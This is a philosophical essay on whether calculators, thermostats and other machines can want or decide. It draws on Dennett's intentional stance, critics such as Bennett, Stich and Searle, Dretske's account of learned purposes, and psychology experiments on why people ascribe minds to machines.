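In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) gives a reason to explain animals' behaviour by wants, but thinks it doesn't apply to thermostats. He agrees with much of Dennett's philosophy of mind but finds him too casual about when we may adopt the intentional stance. Bennett thinks we need a justification for explaining behaviour by wants because chemical and mechanical explanations rest on deeper and more precise principles. His "unity condition" says that such an explanation is justified only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

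He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. This gets it food, but we have no reason to say that it wants food, because a single link between a stimulus and a movement explains everything it does. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills, and responds to various smells and sounds. No single mechanism explains all of these episodes, but in each one the animal did something that would get it food, or at least seemed as if it would. Somebody who understands this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even without knowing which movements it will make.

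A thermostat fails the condition, because one mechanism explains its behaviour too. Bennett still thinks it has the basic structure of wanting, since it does one thing to bring about another. He thinks an ordinary vending machine lacks even that. Its goal can't be to take in coins, because it does nothing to get them. If its goal were to get rid of drinks, it could never mistake a foreign coin for a real one, since any coin that released a drink would serve its goal. It would be frivolous to say that it aims to please its owners.

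A calculator is much like the vending machine. It does nothing to get people to press its keys, and when they do, it processes what they enter. One might object that it adds, divides and takes square roots by different procedures, which have in common only that they produce right answers. This makes the calculator look rather like the animal with many ways of getting food.

The comparison between calculators and animals fails when a result has to be reached in a new way. Someone can find the square root of 747 on a calculator without a root key by guessing a number, multiplying it by itself and adjusting the guess. The calculator can do each multiplication, but it never combines them to find a root. We can predict that an unfamiliar calculator with a root key will give correct roots, but we base this on what engineers want the key to do. Bennett explains that we can expect an animal to get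 food in a new way because it evolved to get food or because it can learn. He sets aside special creation, though he admits that one form of it would also support such predictions. A calculator does have creators, but their wants don't enable it to find new ways of getting a result.

Varied behaviour also helps us tell mistakes from successes. Bennett describes an animal that usually captures flies but sometimes snaps up a bit of bark. It may want flies and mistake the bark for one, or it may just want small dark things. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies. When the calculator shows 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, we could similarly ask whether it was trying to show 14 and failed, or trying to show 20 and succeeded, but nothing else it does would help us decide.

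### When people get sums wrong

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stephen Stich (2011) attacks a different part of Dennett's theory. Someone who adopts the intentional stance assumes that a thing believes and wants what it ought to, but Stich replies that people often don't. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. But a perfectly rational agent could never be bad at sums, so Dennett's theory seems to rule out the most natural explanation.

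A calculator is better at arithmetic than a boy counting change, but that doesn't make it a believer. When the boy makes a mistake, we still think he wants to give the right change, and we expect him to apologise and count it again. When a calculator shows 20 instead of 14, we just find out how it handles the keys, without needing to say what it wants.

Dennett has two possible replies, which Stich calls the hard line and the soft line. The hard line is that we can't coherently describe irrational beliefs and have to switch to another stance when we meet them. Stich thinks this is plainly false, since we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The soft line is that we begin with ideal rationality and adjust for the shortcomings we know about. Stich thinks this is better, and Dennett himself says we should revise the ideal downward as circumstances require.

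But Stich doubts that we have any general idea of what a creature ought to want. He asks whether he should want to father as many children as possible, and whether a frog should. It is no clearer what a calculator ought to want. If we say it ought to want correct answers because people made it to give them, we are inferring its wants from its makers' wants.

Stich also denies that predictability is enough. Dennett once conceded that if we discovered that some apparent people were puppets controlled remotely by Martians, we would have to revise our views about them. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. If the discovery matters, then having beliefs and wants must depend partly on what goes on inside. Suppose, similarly, that a woman in another room receives a calculator's key presses by radio, does the sums and controls the display.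 We could predict the display by assuming that something wants it to be right, but the woman, rather than the calculator, would have that want.

In Stich's own account, we measure other minds against ourselves instead of against an ideal. When we say that somebody believes something, we mean that she is in a state like one we might be in, with similar causes and leading to similar inferences. This explains why we easily understand familiar mistakes but struggle with bizarre ones. It also gives us little reason to think a calculator has beliefs. A calculator showing a 5 infers nothing further from it, whereas a child who believes that 2 and 3 make 5 can infer that two apples and three apples make five apples.

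### What else a want would predict

A creature that wants something will usually do more than one thing about it, so we can test a supposed want by working out what else it should lead the creature to do. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Suppose somebody then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse wants the food, we should expect it to take a fifth step, whereas if it had learned only a series of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air.

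If a calculator wanted to show correct answers, we would expect it to protect its battery, because it can't show any without power, and to resist someone who opens its case and crosses the wires to the display. But an ordinary calculator runs down its battery while nobody is looking at it, and does nothing to stop anyone from opening its case. Many models switch themselves off after a few minutes, but a timer explains this completely.

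Someone might fairly reply that a calculator has no idea that it has a battery, and wants lead to action only together with beliefs. Dennett's rule is to credit a thing with believing the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and a calculator's experience, if we can call it that, is limited to key presses. People also don't always protect what they want. A smoker may want to be healthy and go on smoking, but he may also see doctors, buy nicotine patches and worry about his cough, which gives us reason to believe that he wants to be healthy.

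Saying that a calculator wants correct answers doesn't help us predict what it will do. If it had that want, we might expect it to look after its battery, which it doesn't do. We can avoid this false prediction by adding that it knows only which keys somebody has pressed, and that it can pursue correct answers only by running its usual circuits. But then we can predict only what we could already predict from the circuits, because we have chosen the want to fit the behaviour, as with the lectern.

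*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues (2023) that suggests a similar test. It describes agents as systems that would adapt what they do if they were aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way. Crossing a calculator's wires changes what its signals do, but the calculator keeps sending the same ones. A thermostat connected to a fan instead of a heater doesn't adapt either. Neither device is aware of the change, as the definition requires, but neither has any means of becoming aware of it.

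We may not be able to apply such tests entirely from the outside. A passage on the Alignment Forum, headed *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent*, suggests that an intentional description should have to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. It adds that to do this well, the description would have to reflect the actual causes of the behaviour, which means making assumptions about how the system works inside. We don't need such assumptions for a calculator, because we already know how it works.

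### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by which outputs follow which inputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. They leave out the design stance, although for a calculator the device description serves much the same purpose.

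Their method begins with many possible devices and many possible agents. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the outputs that an observer has actually seen, and a weighted average of these probabilities measures how well the devices or the agents explain the behaviour. If the observer starts out thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

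Here A is the average for the agents and D is the average for the devices. In one version, a hypothesis that takes n bits to write down has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. In this method, an agent usually takes the best action for its goal but can make some mistakes.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, so it is much easier to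 say that it wants to win.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows more than 100 trillion different devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons. The method classed some paths as more like a device's and others as more like an agent's. A triangle could switch to a different balloon and still count as an agent, as long as it didn't switch often.

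This example applies the formula to the cheap calculator, using invented numbers. There is one device hypothesis, that the calculator carries out operations in the order they are entered and keeps eight digits, and one agent hypothesis, that the calculator wants to show the right answer. Both have the same weight, and each assigns a probability of 0.99 to the display it predicts. The agent hypothesis assigns 0.01 to each of the wrong displays.

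| Keys | Display | Probability if a device | Probability if an agent | P(agent) so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 2 + 3 × 4 = | 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 ÷ 3 × 3 = | 0.9999999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

After the first sum, the two hypotheses are still equally likely, because both predicted a 5. For the whole series, D is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97, and A is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. The probability that the calculator is an agent falls to about one in ten thousand.

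A defender could change the agent hypothesis to say that the calculator wants to carry out operations in the order of entry and keep eight digits. It would then predict every display as well as the device hypothesis does. But its description has to contain the same rule and also say that the calculator wants to follow it. If this addition takes five bits, the agent hypothesis has 1/32 of the device hypothesis's weight, and the probability that the calculator is an agent is 1/33, or about 3 per cent. Entering more sums won't change this, because both hypotheses predict the same displays.

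The result depends partly on how one sets the weights, and Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability. One can always describe an agent as a device by adding a general program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. So if only length counts, describing something as an agent can never shorten the description by more than the length of that program. If the weights also penalise slow computation, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the method counts the steps a device computes but not the steps an agent spends planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

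Even a probability close to 1 wouldn't convince everyone that a system wants something. AlphaGo's network doesn't compare alternatives when it plays without looking ahead, so it makes no choice in McCarthy's sense, even though it is easiest to describe as wanting to win. Dennett would say it does want to win if that description predicts its moves reliably and nothing simpler does. Stich would also ask whether anything inside the network has the role that a want has in us.

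## Why do people speak as if machines decide and want?

People often say that a machine wants something without checking whether this predicts its behaviour better than a simpler description would. Psychologists have studied what prompts people to say this, and one of their best-known experiments used things even simpler than calculators.

### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds.

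Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as persons. Half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, and 35 of the 36 used a word like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. These answers show how closely the viewers agreed about the characters, but only the first group's answers show that people see characters without prompting.

When a shape and the door moved together in Heider and Simmel's film, every viewer saw the shape pushing or pulling the door, although the door could equally well have been moving the shape. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes keep moving by themselves and the door never does. They predicted that if the door had moved by itself and the triangle hadn't, people would have seen the door push the triangle. A calculator resembles the door because it normally does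 nothing until somebody presses a key.

Once viewers see a shape as alive, they usually see it as wanting something. If the triangle is chasing the disc, it seems to want to catch it. But the movement alone doesn't determine what viewers think a shape wants. The disc might enter the house to hide, to look for something, or because the triangle pushed it. Of the 14 women in the first group who gave a cause, 11 said it was hiding or running for shelter, presumably because the triangles were fighting at the time. A third group, of 44, saw the film in reverse, and their stories varied much more. In one scene, where the large triangle moved in front of the other two shapes, four women said the small shapes were chasing it and five said it was leading them.

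Heider and Simmel themselves described the film with words like "chase" and "fight" because a geometrical description would have been too complicated. Dennett could therefore say that the viewers had found a real pattern. But the cardboard wanted nothing, and if anyone wanted the triangle to catch the disc, it was the people who moved the pieces, as with Stich's remote-controlled puppets.

### Planning and feeling

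People don't treat having a mind as a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet. Most surveys asked about one of 18 mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel hungry.

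Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. They called one experience and the other agency, which here means roughly the capacity to plan and act. The numbers below show how closely some of the capacities followed each dimension, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
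| Desire | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

In the survey, desire meant longing or hoping for things, and it was related to both dimensions. Deciding wasn't on the list, but the most similar capacities were probably planning and self-control, which both belong mainly with agency. This may be why "the computer decided to restart" sounds less odd than "the computer longed to restart". "Want" can mean either longing or merely having a goal, so people can easily apply it to a machine without being clear about which they mean.

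People only said which of two characters had *more* of a capacity, so someone could rank a robot above a frog for planning without believing that the robot plans anything. The dimensions also depend on how these particular characters differ, so a survey that compared twelve machines and a person might well have produced different ones.

### Gadgets that misbehave

People are more likely to talk as if a machine has a mind when it is unpredictable than when it is reliable. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. If it starts, the driver makes no inferences about it, but if it doesn't, she attributes a mind to it and gets angry at it.

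In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues asked 49 students how often their computers gave them trouble and how far the computers appeared to have minds of their own. Students who reported more trouble tended to see more of a mind in their computers, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students rated how far their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and here the correlation with trouble was 0.34. But the trouble may not be the cause, because students with troublesome computers may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they know about computers.

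The next experiment dealt with this by changing only the description of a machine. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Each person read predictable descriptions of some gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of others, and rated each gadget from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) on questions such as whether it had intentions, consciousness or a mind of its own. The gadgets described as unpredictable averaged 2.02, and those described as predictable averaged 1.69.

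People rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they did not simply like those gadgets more. Waytz and colleagues also checked whether people just associate unpredictability with humans. Of 39 other people they asked, 24 said predictable movement was more typical of humans.

Waytz and colleagues think people attribute minds partly because they want to understand and control what is around them. People attributed more of a mind to machine-like and other nonhuman things when they were paid to predict their behavior accurately. In a final experiment, thinking of something as humanlike made it *seem* more predictable and easier to understand. Dennett's test instead requires the predictions to come true. A driver who calls her car stubborn may feel that she understands it better without being able to predict whether it will start tomorrow.

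Waytz and colleagues mention that it also matters how much a thing resembles a human being and how much the person needs company. An ordinary calculator has no face, offers little companionship, and gives the same answer every time, so it makes sense that people rarely talk about its wishes. If these findings are right, people should speak as if the calculator that adds a random digit to every answer has a mind more often than they do about an ordinary one, even though the random digit makes it no better at wanting or choosing.

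### Choosing an explanation for a robot

Researchers can ask people how they would explain a machine's behavior rather than whether it has a mind. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Below each story was a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Scores ran from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

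The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side, but averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to about 78. Individual answers tended towards the ends of the scale, which suggests that people usually preferred one explanation to a mix of the two. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska later developed a test to measure such differences between people, which they described in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021).

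Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average was significantly above 0. But an average of 0 would have required every participant to push the slider to the mechanical end for every story, so this test was very easy to pass. It is also hard to say whether the average of 40.73 is high, because they had no comparison with a person or with a machine that doesn't look human. When they tried using a person, participants found the mechanical explanations strange and the person robotic.

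The wording also causes problems. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences on a scale from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3, close to the middle, and Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 of the pairs. They acknowledge that people may still read the final sentences in different ways. The slider also didn't let people rate both explanations as good or both as bad.

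### Whether people mean it literally

People can choose the mental explanation without believing that iCub is curious. Marchesi and colleagues say that people may only be treating the robot *as if* it had mental states. They describe an earlier experiment in which people explained the behaviour of robots and humans in similarly mental terms, but were less confident about the robots.

People's behavior is also a poor guide to what they believe. In 2000, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people treated computers socially while denying that computers have minds. For example, people rated a computer more highly when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. Nass and Moon thought people did this out of habit, without thinking about what a computer is. Such politeness involves neither a literal belief that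 the computer has feelings nor a figure of speech.

Waytz and colleagues tried to exclude figurative answers by telling people to take the questions about gadgets literally. Unpredictability made a difference, but the averages of 2.02 and 1.69 are both close to "not at all", so these people hardly attributed minds to any of the gadgets. In another experiment, 23 volunteers answered similar questions in a brain scanner. Their brain activity resembled that of people thinking about other people's minds, which Waytz and colleagues took as evidence that the answers weren't merely metaphorical. But people who read novels also think about the characters' minds, even though they know the characters don't exist.

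Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 per cent of people scolded their computers when the computers failed to comply, and 73 per cent cursed them. What else people conclude about a machine is a better test of whether they think it wants something than how they talk to it or about it. Someone who says "it doesn't want to print" and then checks the cable, without considering how to persuade the printer, probably means only that it isn't printing.

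The words may also be changing their meaning. Fossa's *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* describes how people extend words for living things to machines because the machines do similar work. They often put the words in inverted commas at first, to show that the fit is imperfect. A person who says that a calculator "wants" another number may therefore mean it literally, but in a sense that doesn't require a mind. Surveys that ask for a literal answer don't usually show which sense the person means.

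Programs that hold conversations make this harder to understand because they answer in the words people use about themselves. In a 2024 experiment with ChatGPT, the sociologists Fabian Anicker and Florian Flaßhoff found that some people regarded it as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares how people see minds in several kinds of AI, and reports that these perceptions relate to moral judgements differently for AIs than for other things. One difference is how much it matters to those judgements whether people think the thing can feel.

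### What a survey can settle

Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper by warning against using the common meanings of "machine" and "think" to decide whether machines can think. Fossa recounts that Turing thought this would leave the question to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

A poll is useful evidence about what "want" means, since the meaning depends on how people use the word. But people who agree about the meaning can still be wrong about a particular case. Almost everyone who watched the cardboard triangle described it as a living thing, and anyone who meant this literally was mistaken.

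The experiments show that people attribute wants partly in response to independent movement, unpredictability and their own need to make sense of things. All of these can occur without any wants, so an attribution alone is not strong evidence that a thing wants something. The attribution may still be true. The same cues lead people to say that a dog wants to catch a rabbit, and they are usually right. To find out whether they are right about a machine, we need evidence about the machine itself.

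### Agency as something people ascribe

Some social scientists would reject this last step, because they think there is nothing inside the machine to find. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people ascribe to one another, not a property that an individual has. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the situation. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who says it isn't useful to talk of having more or less agency. They also quote Anicker and colleagues, who would stop asking what agency is and ask instead how people tell agents from non-agents.

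Accountability is central to their view. They adopt an account of agency that has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame what one does, and recognise one's rights and duties. To test whether a program is an agent, they suggest asking its users whether they would blame it for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return.

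This view works well for some kinds of standing. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars. A car can lose that permission overnight without any change to its machinery, so the permission isn't part of the machinery. They also suspect that companies have an interest in persuading the public that their programs are agents, because the programs could then be blamed in the companies' place. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on their view of agency, since a dog wants things and its owner may still be liable when it bites someone.

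The view is much less convincing about wanting and deciding. Enslaved people wanted things and made decisions, even where the law and their owners refused to treat them as agents. The refusal was wrong partly because they did want and decide. Timaite and Castelle could answer that enslaved people recognised one another as agents, but a person stranded alone from childhood would still want food and decide where to look for it.

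Ascribing agency is itself an act. If people are agents only because others ascribe agency to them, those others must already be able to recognise people and hold them to account. Even if people confer agency on one another all at once, as they jointly make pieces of paper into money, they must already have beliefs and wants to do so, and the joint practice can't be the source of those.

Timaite and Castelle also don't consistently treat ascription as enough to make something an agent. They say that language models are agents for the researchers who ascribe scheming to them, but they also compare those researchers to witch-doctors. They find little real agency in current programs, partly because the programs lack flexibility and have only a tenuous relation to the world their words describe. These are claims about what the programs can do, and their truth doesn't depend on what anyone ascribes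 to the programs.

On their view, an ordinary calculator is clearly not an agent. If a shopkeeper presses the wrong key and overcharges a customer, the customer expects him, not the calculator, to apologize. If everybody began to blame calculators instead, and courts accepted this, calculators would have a new place in the practice of blame, but we would have no reason to expect blame to make them try harder.

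## Whose purpose is served when a calculator gets the right answer?

Suppose a fault leaves the carry into a calculator's ones column permanently on, and somebody enters 2 + 2. The stuck carry is the only input that is on in the ones column, so that column gives 1. The twos column adds two 1s, which gives 0 and carries a 1 into the fours column. The result is binary 101, so the calculator shows 5.

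The fault breaks no law of physics. Every gate gave the output that its inputs and condition determined, and an engineer who knew about the stuck carry could have predicted the 5. But most people would say the calculator got the sum wrong, so they must be judging it by a standard other than the laws of physics.

The standard can change while the calculator stays the same. A straight fence has one more post than it has panels, so two panels followed by another two need five posts. If a farmer kept the faulty calculator to work out how many posts to buy, 5 would be the right answer, and repairing the calculator would make it give her the wrong number. People supply the standard in both cases. But if the farmer wants to know how many apples she has and counts five when there are four, she fails by her own standard, whatever anyone else wants from her. A calculator that wanted to give right answers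 would also need its own standard.

### Thirsty men and thirsty lawns

Searle explains the difference with three sentences about thirst, quoted in Jafarov's *Intentionality and Perception* (2019). A man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. If this is true, he has a desire that is about water, whether or not anybody else knows of it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and many philosophers call it original. If the man says his lawn is thirsty, he is only describing how readily it would absorb water. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. The third sentence is French for "I am very thirsty". It really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs.

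A calculator illustrates both derived and as-if intentionality. The 5 on its display is about a number in the way that the French sentence is about thirst. Someone who says the calculator is trying to add is talking about it the way the man talks about his lawn. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) suggests that such talk comes naturally because tools extend their users' purposes. People therefore describe tools in terms of those purposes, saying, for example, that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide.

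In a later lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that even the 1s and 0s in a circuit depend on people. The circuit contains only voltages, and engineers count one level as a 1 and another as a 0. He concludes that nobody could discover from the physics alone that something is computing. He says that the wall behind him is running a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matches the program's structure. He concedes that a stricter definition of computing that required the right causal relations between states could probably exclude the wall.

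This concession matters for the faulty calculator. An engineer who had never heard of arithmetic could discover that one wire in the adder stays on regardless of the state of the others. That is a fact about the circuit, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. But she couldn't learn from measuring voltages that the wire ought to switch off.

### What Searle asked McCarthy

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three. Searle thinks anyone who takes this answer seriously should consider that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. In his view, a piece of metal on the wall isn't a candidate for beliefs like these.

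Searle objects first that a theory like McCarthy's, which gives thermostats beliefs, must be false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats and adding machines don't. He openly says that he is asserting this without argument, so it can't persuade McCarthy. His second objection is that the theory no longer explains what it was supposed to explain, which is how minds differ from thermostats and livers, because it gives thermostats minds too.

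Searle later extended this complaint to anyone who rejects his distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. He argues that everything obeys laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, as if it were following a rule or acting on a desire. Without the distinction, everything would be mental. Jafarov considers this unfair to Dennett, who had foreseen the problem. Dennett meant his answer about the lectern to exclude things whose behaviour we can predict just as easily without mentioning wants.

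A theory can also put thermostats and people on one scale and still explain how they differ, just as a theory of temperature covers both ice and steam. Searle's objection works only against someone who says the thermostat has the three beliefs and doesn't say what more there is to people.

His own explanation of the difference is incomplete. He says that people are machines and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he leaves it to science to find out which powers these are. Until somebody does, his account gives us no feature to look for in a device.

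### Nothing at stake

John Haugeland thought that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Someone who cares about a sum may check it twice, worry about it, and feel relieved when it comes out right. A calculator does none of this, and *Semantic Engines* (Haugeland, 1981) helps explain why it works well anyway.

Haugeland describes a formal system as a kind of game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. Nothing outside the game is relevant to it, and neither is any feature of the tokens that the rules ignore. In peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg she jumped over, and tries to end with a single peg in the centre. Haugeland invents a second game in which the player moves dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. The games look nothing alike, but they are formally the same because every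 position and move in one has a counterpart in the other.

A computer is a formal system that manipulates symbols automatically, and what the symbols mean has no effect on how it does so. A nurse who uses a calculator for the price of two coffees and then for a child's dose of morphine will be far more careful about the dose, but the calculator follows its rules the same way in both cases.

This shows that calculating doesn't require caring, but it leaves open whether something built from such steps could care. A brain cell also responds only to the chemicals and currents that reach it, and people care about things. The better evidence that a calculator doesn't care is that nothing it does depends on how the sum turns out.

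Even a program that seems to demand something may have nothing at stake. In a 2017 post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, Jenny Davis discusses WannaCry, a virus that locked people's files and demanded money beside a ticking clock. She says that the virus has efficacy but not agency, since it could collect the money without wanting it. The criminals who spread it wanted the money, and the US National Security Agency had earlier exploited the same weakness in Windows because it wanted intelligence. A tool can thus serve several people's purposes, even if those purposes differ.

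*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines the view that machines have at most derived agency, so that whatever a Mars rover does is an extension of what its engineers do, even when it surprises them. Lynne Rudder Baker defended a similar view in 1981. She argued that agents must be able to form intentions, that forming one means thinking "I shall do this", and that no machine can think of itself as "I". Berkich replies that this requirement would exclude many human actions. A caveman who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think about himself. In Berkich's view, he needs only to want safety, believe that climbing will get it, and climb because of that desire and belief.

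Baker later accepted that a dog can dig up a bone from its own point of view without any concept of itself. This weaker requirement hardly helps the case for a calculator, because a calculator has nothing like the dog's desire for the bone, and only its users clearly want the answer.

### Learning what a signal is good for

Dretske tried to say what would make a purpose the device's own. Unlike Dennett, he didn't appeal to interpreters, and *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his reason. He wanted to build a mind out of parts that don't already have minds, so his recipe for thought couldn't include what somebody else thinks about the thing, just as a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among its ingredients.

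A compass needle indicates north because the earth's magnetic field moves it, and it would do so even if nobody ever read it. If somebody puts a magnet beside the compass, the needle points wherever the combined fields push it, which is a mistake only in relation to a person's purpose of finding north. So indicating something doesn't by itself give a state a standard for being right or wrong.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that learning can supply a purpose. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Some state of the jay's brain indicates that an orange and black butterfly is in front of it. Afterward, this state makes the jay turn away. The state gained control over the jay's movements because of what it indicates, and Dretske says this made it the jay's own reason for turning away. It also gained the function of indicating monarchs, so it can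 now be wrong. If the jay turns away from a viceroy, a similar butterfly that Dretske took to be harmless, it has made a mistake by a standard that no observer had to set.

Another set of the course notes, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV*, presents a problem for this account. A vending machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material but not its value, so it will accept a worthless metal disc with the same properties. Similarly, the jay's muscles respond to the electrical and chemical properties of its brain states, so what those states are about seems to have no effect on the muscles. Dretske answers that the chemistry explains how the state moves the jay today, while what the state indicates explains why the jay's brain came to work this way.

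An ordinary calculator fails his test. When somebody presses the 2, the pattern 0010 in the register indicates which key she pressed. This helps explain why the pattern affects the display, but only through what the engineers knew and wanted. They connected the register to the adder because the pattern indicates the key, so this was their reason for the wiring and never the calculator's reason for anything.

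To pass, a device would need at least three things: states that indicate conditions around it, some result that makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to that result, and connections that change accordingly. Imagine a calculator that starts with random connections between its keys and its display, and has an extra key marked "Right". Whenever its user presses "Right", the connections that produced the last answer get stronger. After thousands of sums, the patterns for 2 and 3 together produce a 5 because giving that answer to those key presses led somebody to press "Right".

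On Dretske's account, there is a good case that these patterns have become the device's own reasons. But its goal would be to get the "Right" key pressed, not to do correct arithmetic. If the farmer had trained it to count fence posts, it would show a 5 for 2 + 2, and this would be a success by the standard it had learned. Its teacher chooses what to reward, but this alone doesn't make the reasons hers. A dog trained with biscuits sits because it wants the biscuit, even though its trainer chose what to reward.

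Jerry Fodor objected that the account needs a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its function and the time when it can be mistaken. Suppose a worn contact sometimes produces the pattern for 2 during training, although nobody has pressed the key. Nothing seems to determine whether the pattern was already wrong on those occasions or was coming to mean "somebody has pressed 2 or the contact has slipped".

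The account also implies that unlearned behaviour has no reasons behind it. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, so on this account it has no reason of its own for doing it. Dretske accepted that consequence. It is plausible for the cuckoo, but less so for a newborn baby's hunger.

### A coin checker goes to Panama

Dennett thinks the search for purposes that are truly a thing's own rests on a mistake. His example is the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other coins. If it accepts a metal disc of the right size and weight, that is an error. Only the intentions of the people who make and use the part make it a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and discs.

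Suppose somebody ships a coin detector from a US vending machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so vending machines can't tell the two apart. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa was an error. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks franchise chooses the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting a US quarter is the error, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

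Searle and Fodor could accept all of this, since they think the device's states have only derived intentionality. Dennett's disagreement with them is about people. He imagines somebody who wants to see the 25th century and has her body frozen inside a robot, which must keep her safe until 2401. She can't guide it while unconscious, so it has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans, and bargain with other robots that have similar passengers. It might adopt projects she would have hated. Defenders of original intentionality hold that its purposes would still derive only from hers.

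But evolution built people in much the same way. Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines for their genes, and people's purposes can diverge from the spread of their genes just as the robot's can diverge from its passenger's safety. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived because something else shaped it for an end, so are ours. He concludes that there is no deeper fact about what people's thoughts mean than there is about whether Q means a quarter or a balboa.

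Searle can reply that the robot's purposes derive from a woman who really had purposes, while people had nobody to borrow theirs from, since genes want nothing and natural selection foresees nothing. Dennett admits that it looks embarrassing to derive real purposes from figurative ones. He answers in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* that competence doesn't have to come from something that understands. Darwin showed that a process can make a perfect machine without knowing how, and Turing showed that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thinks understanding like ours arose from such processes.

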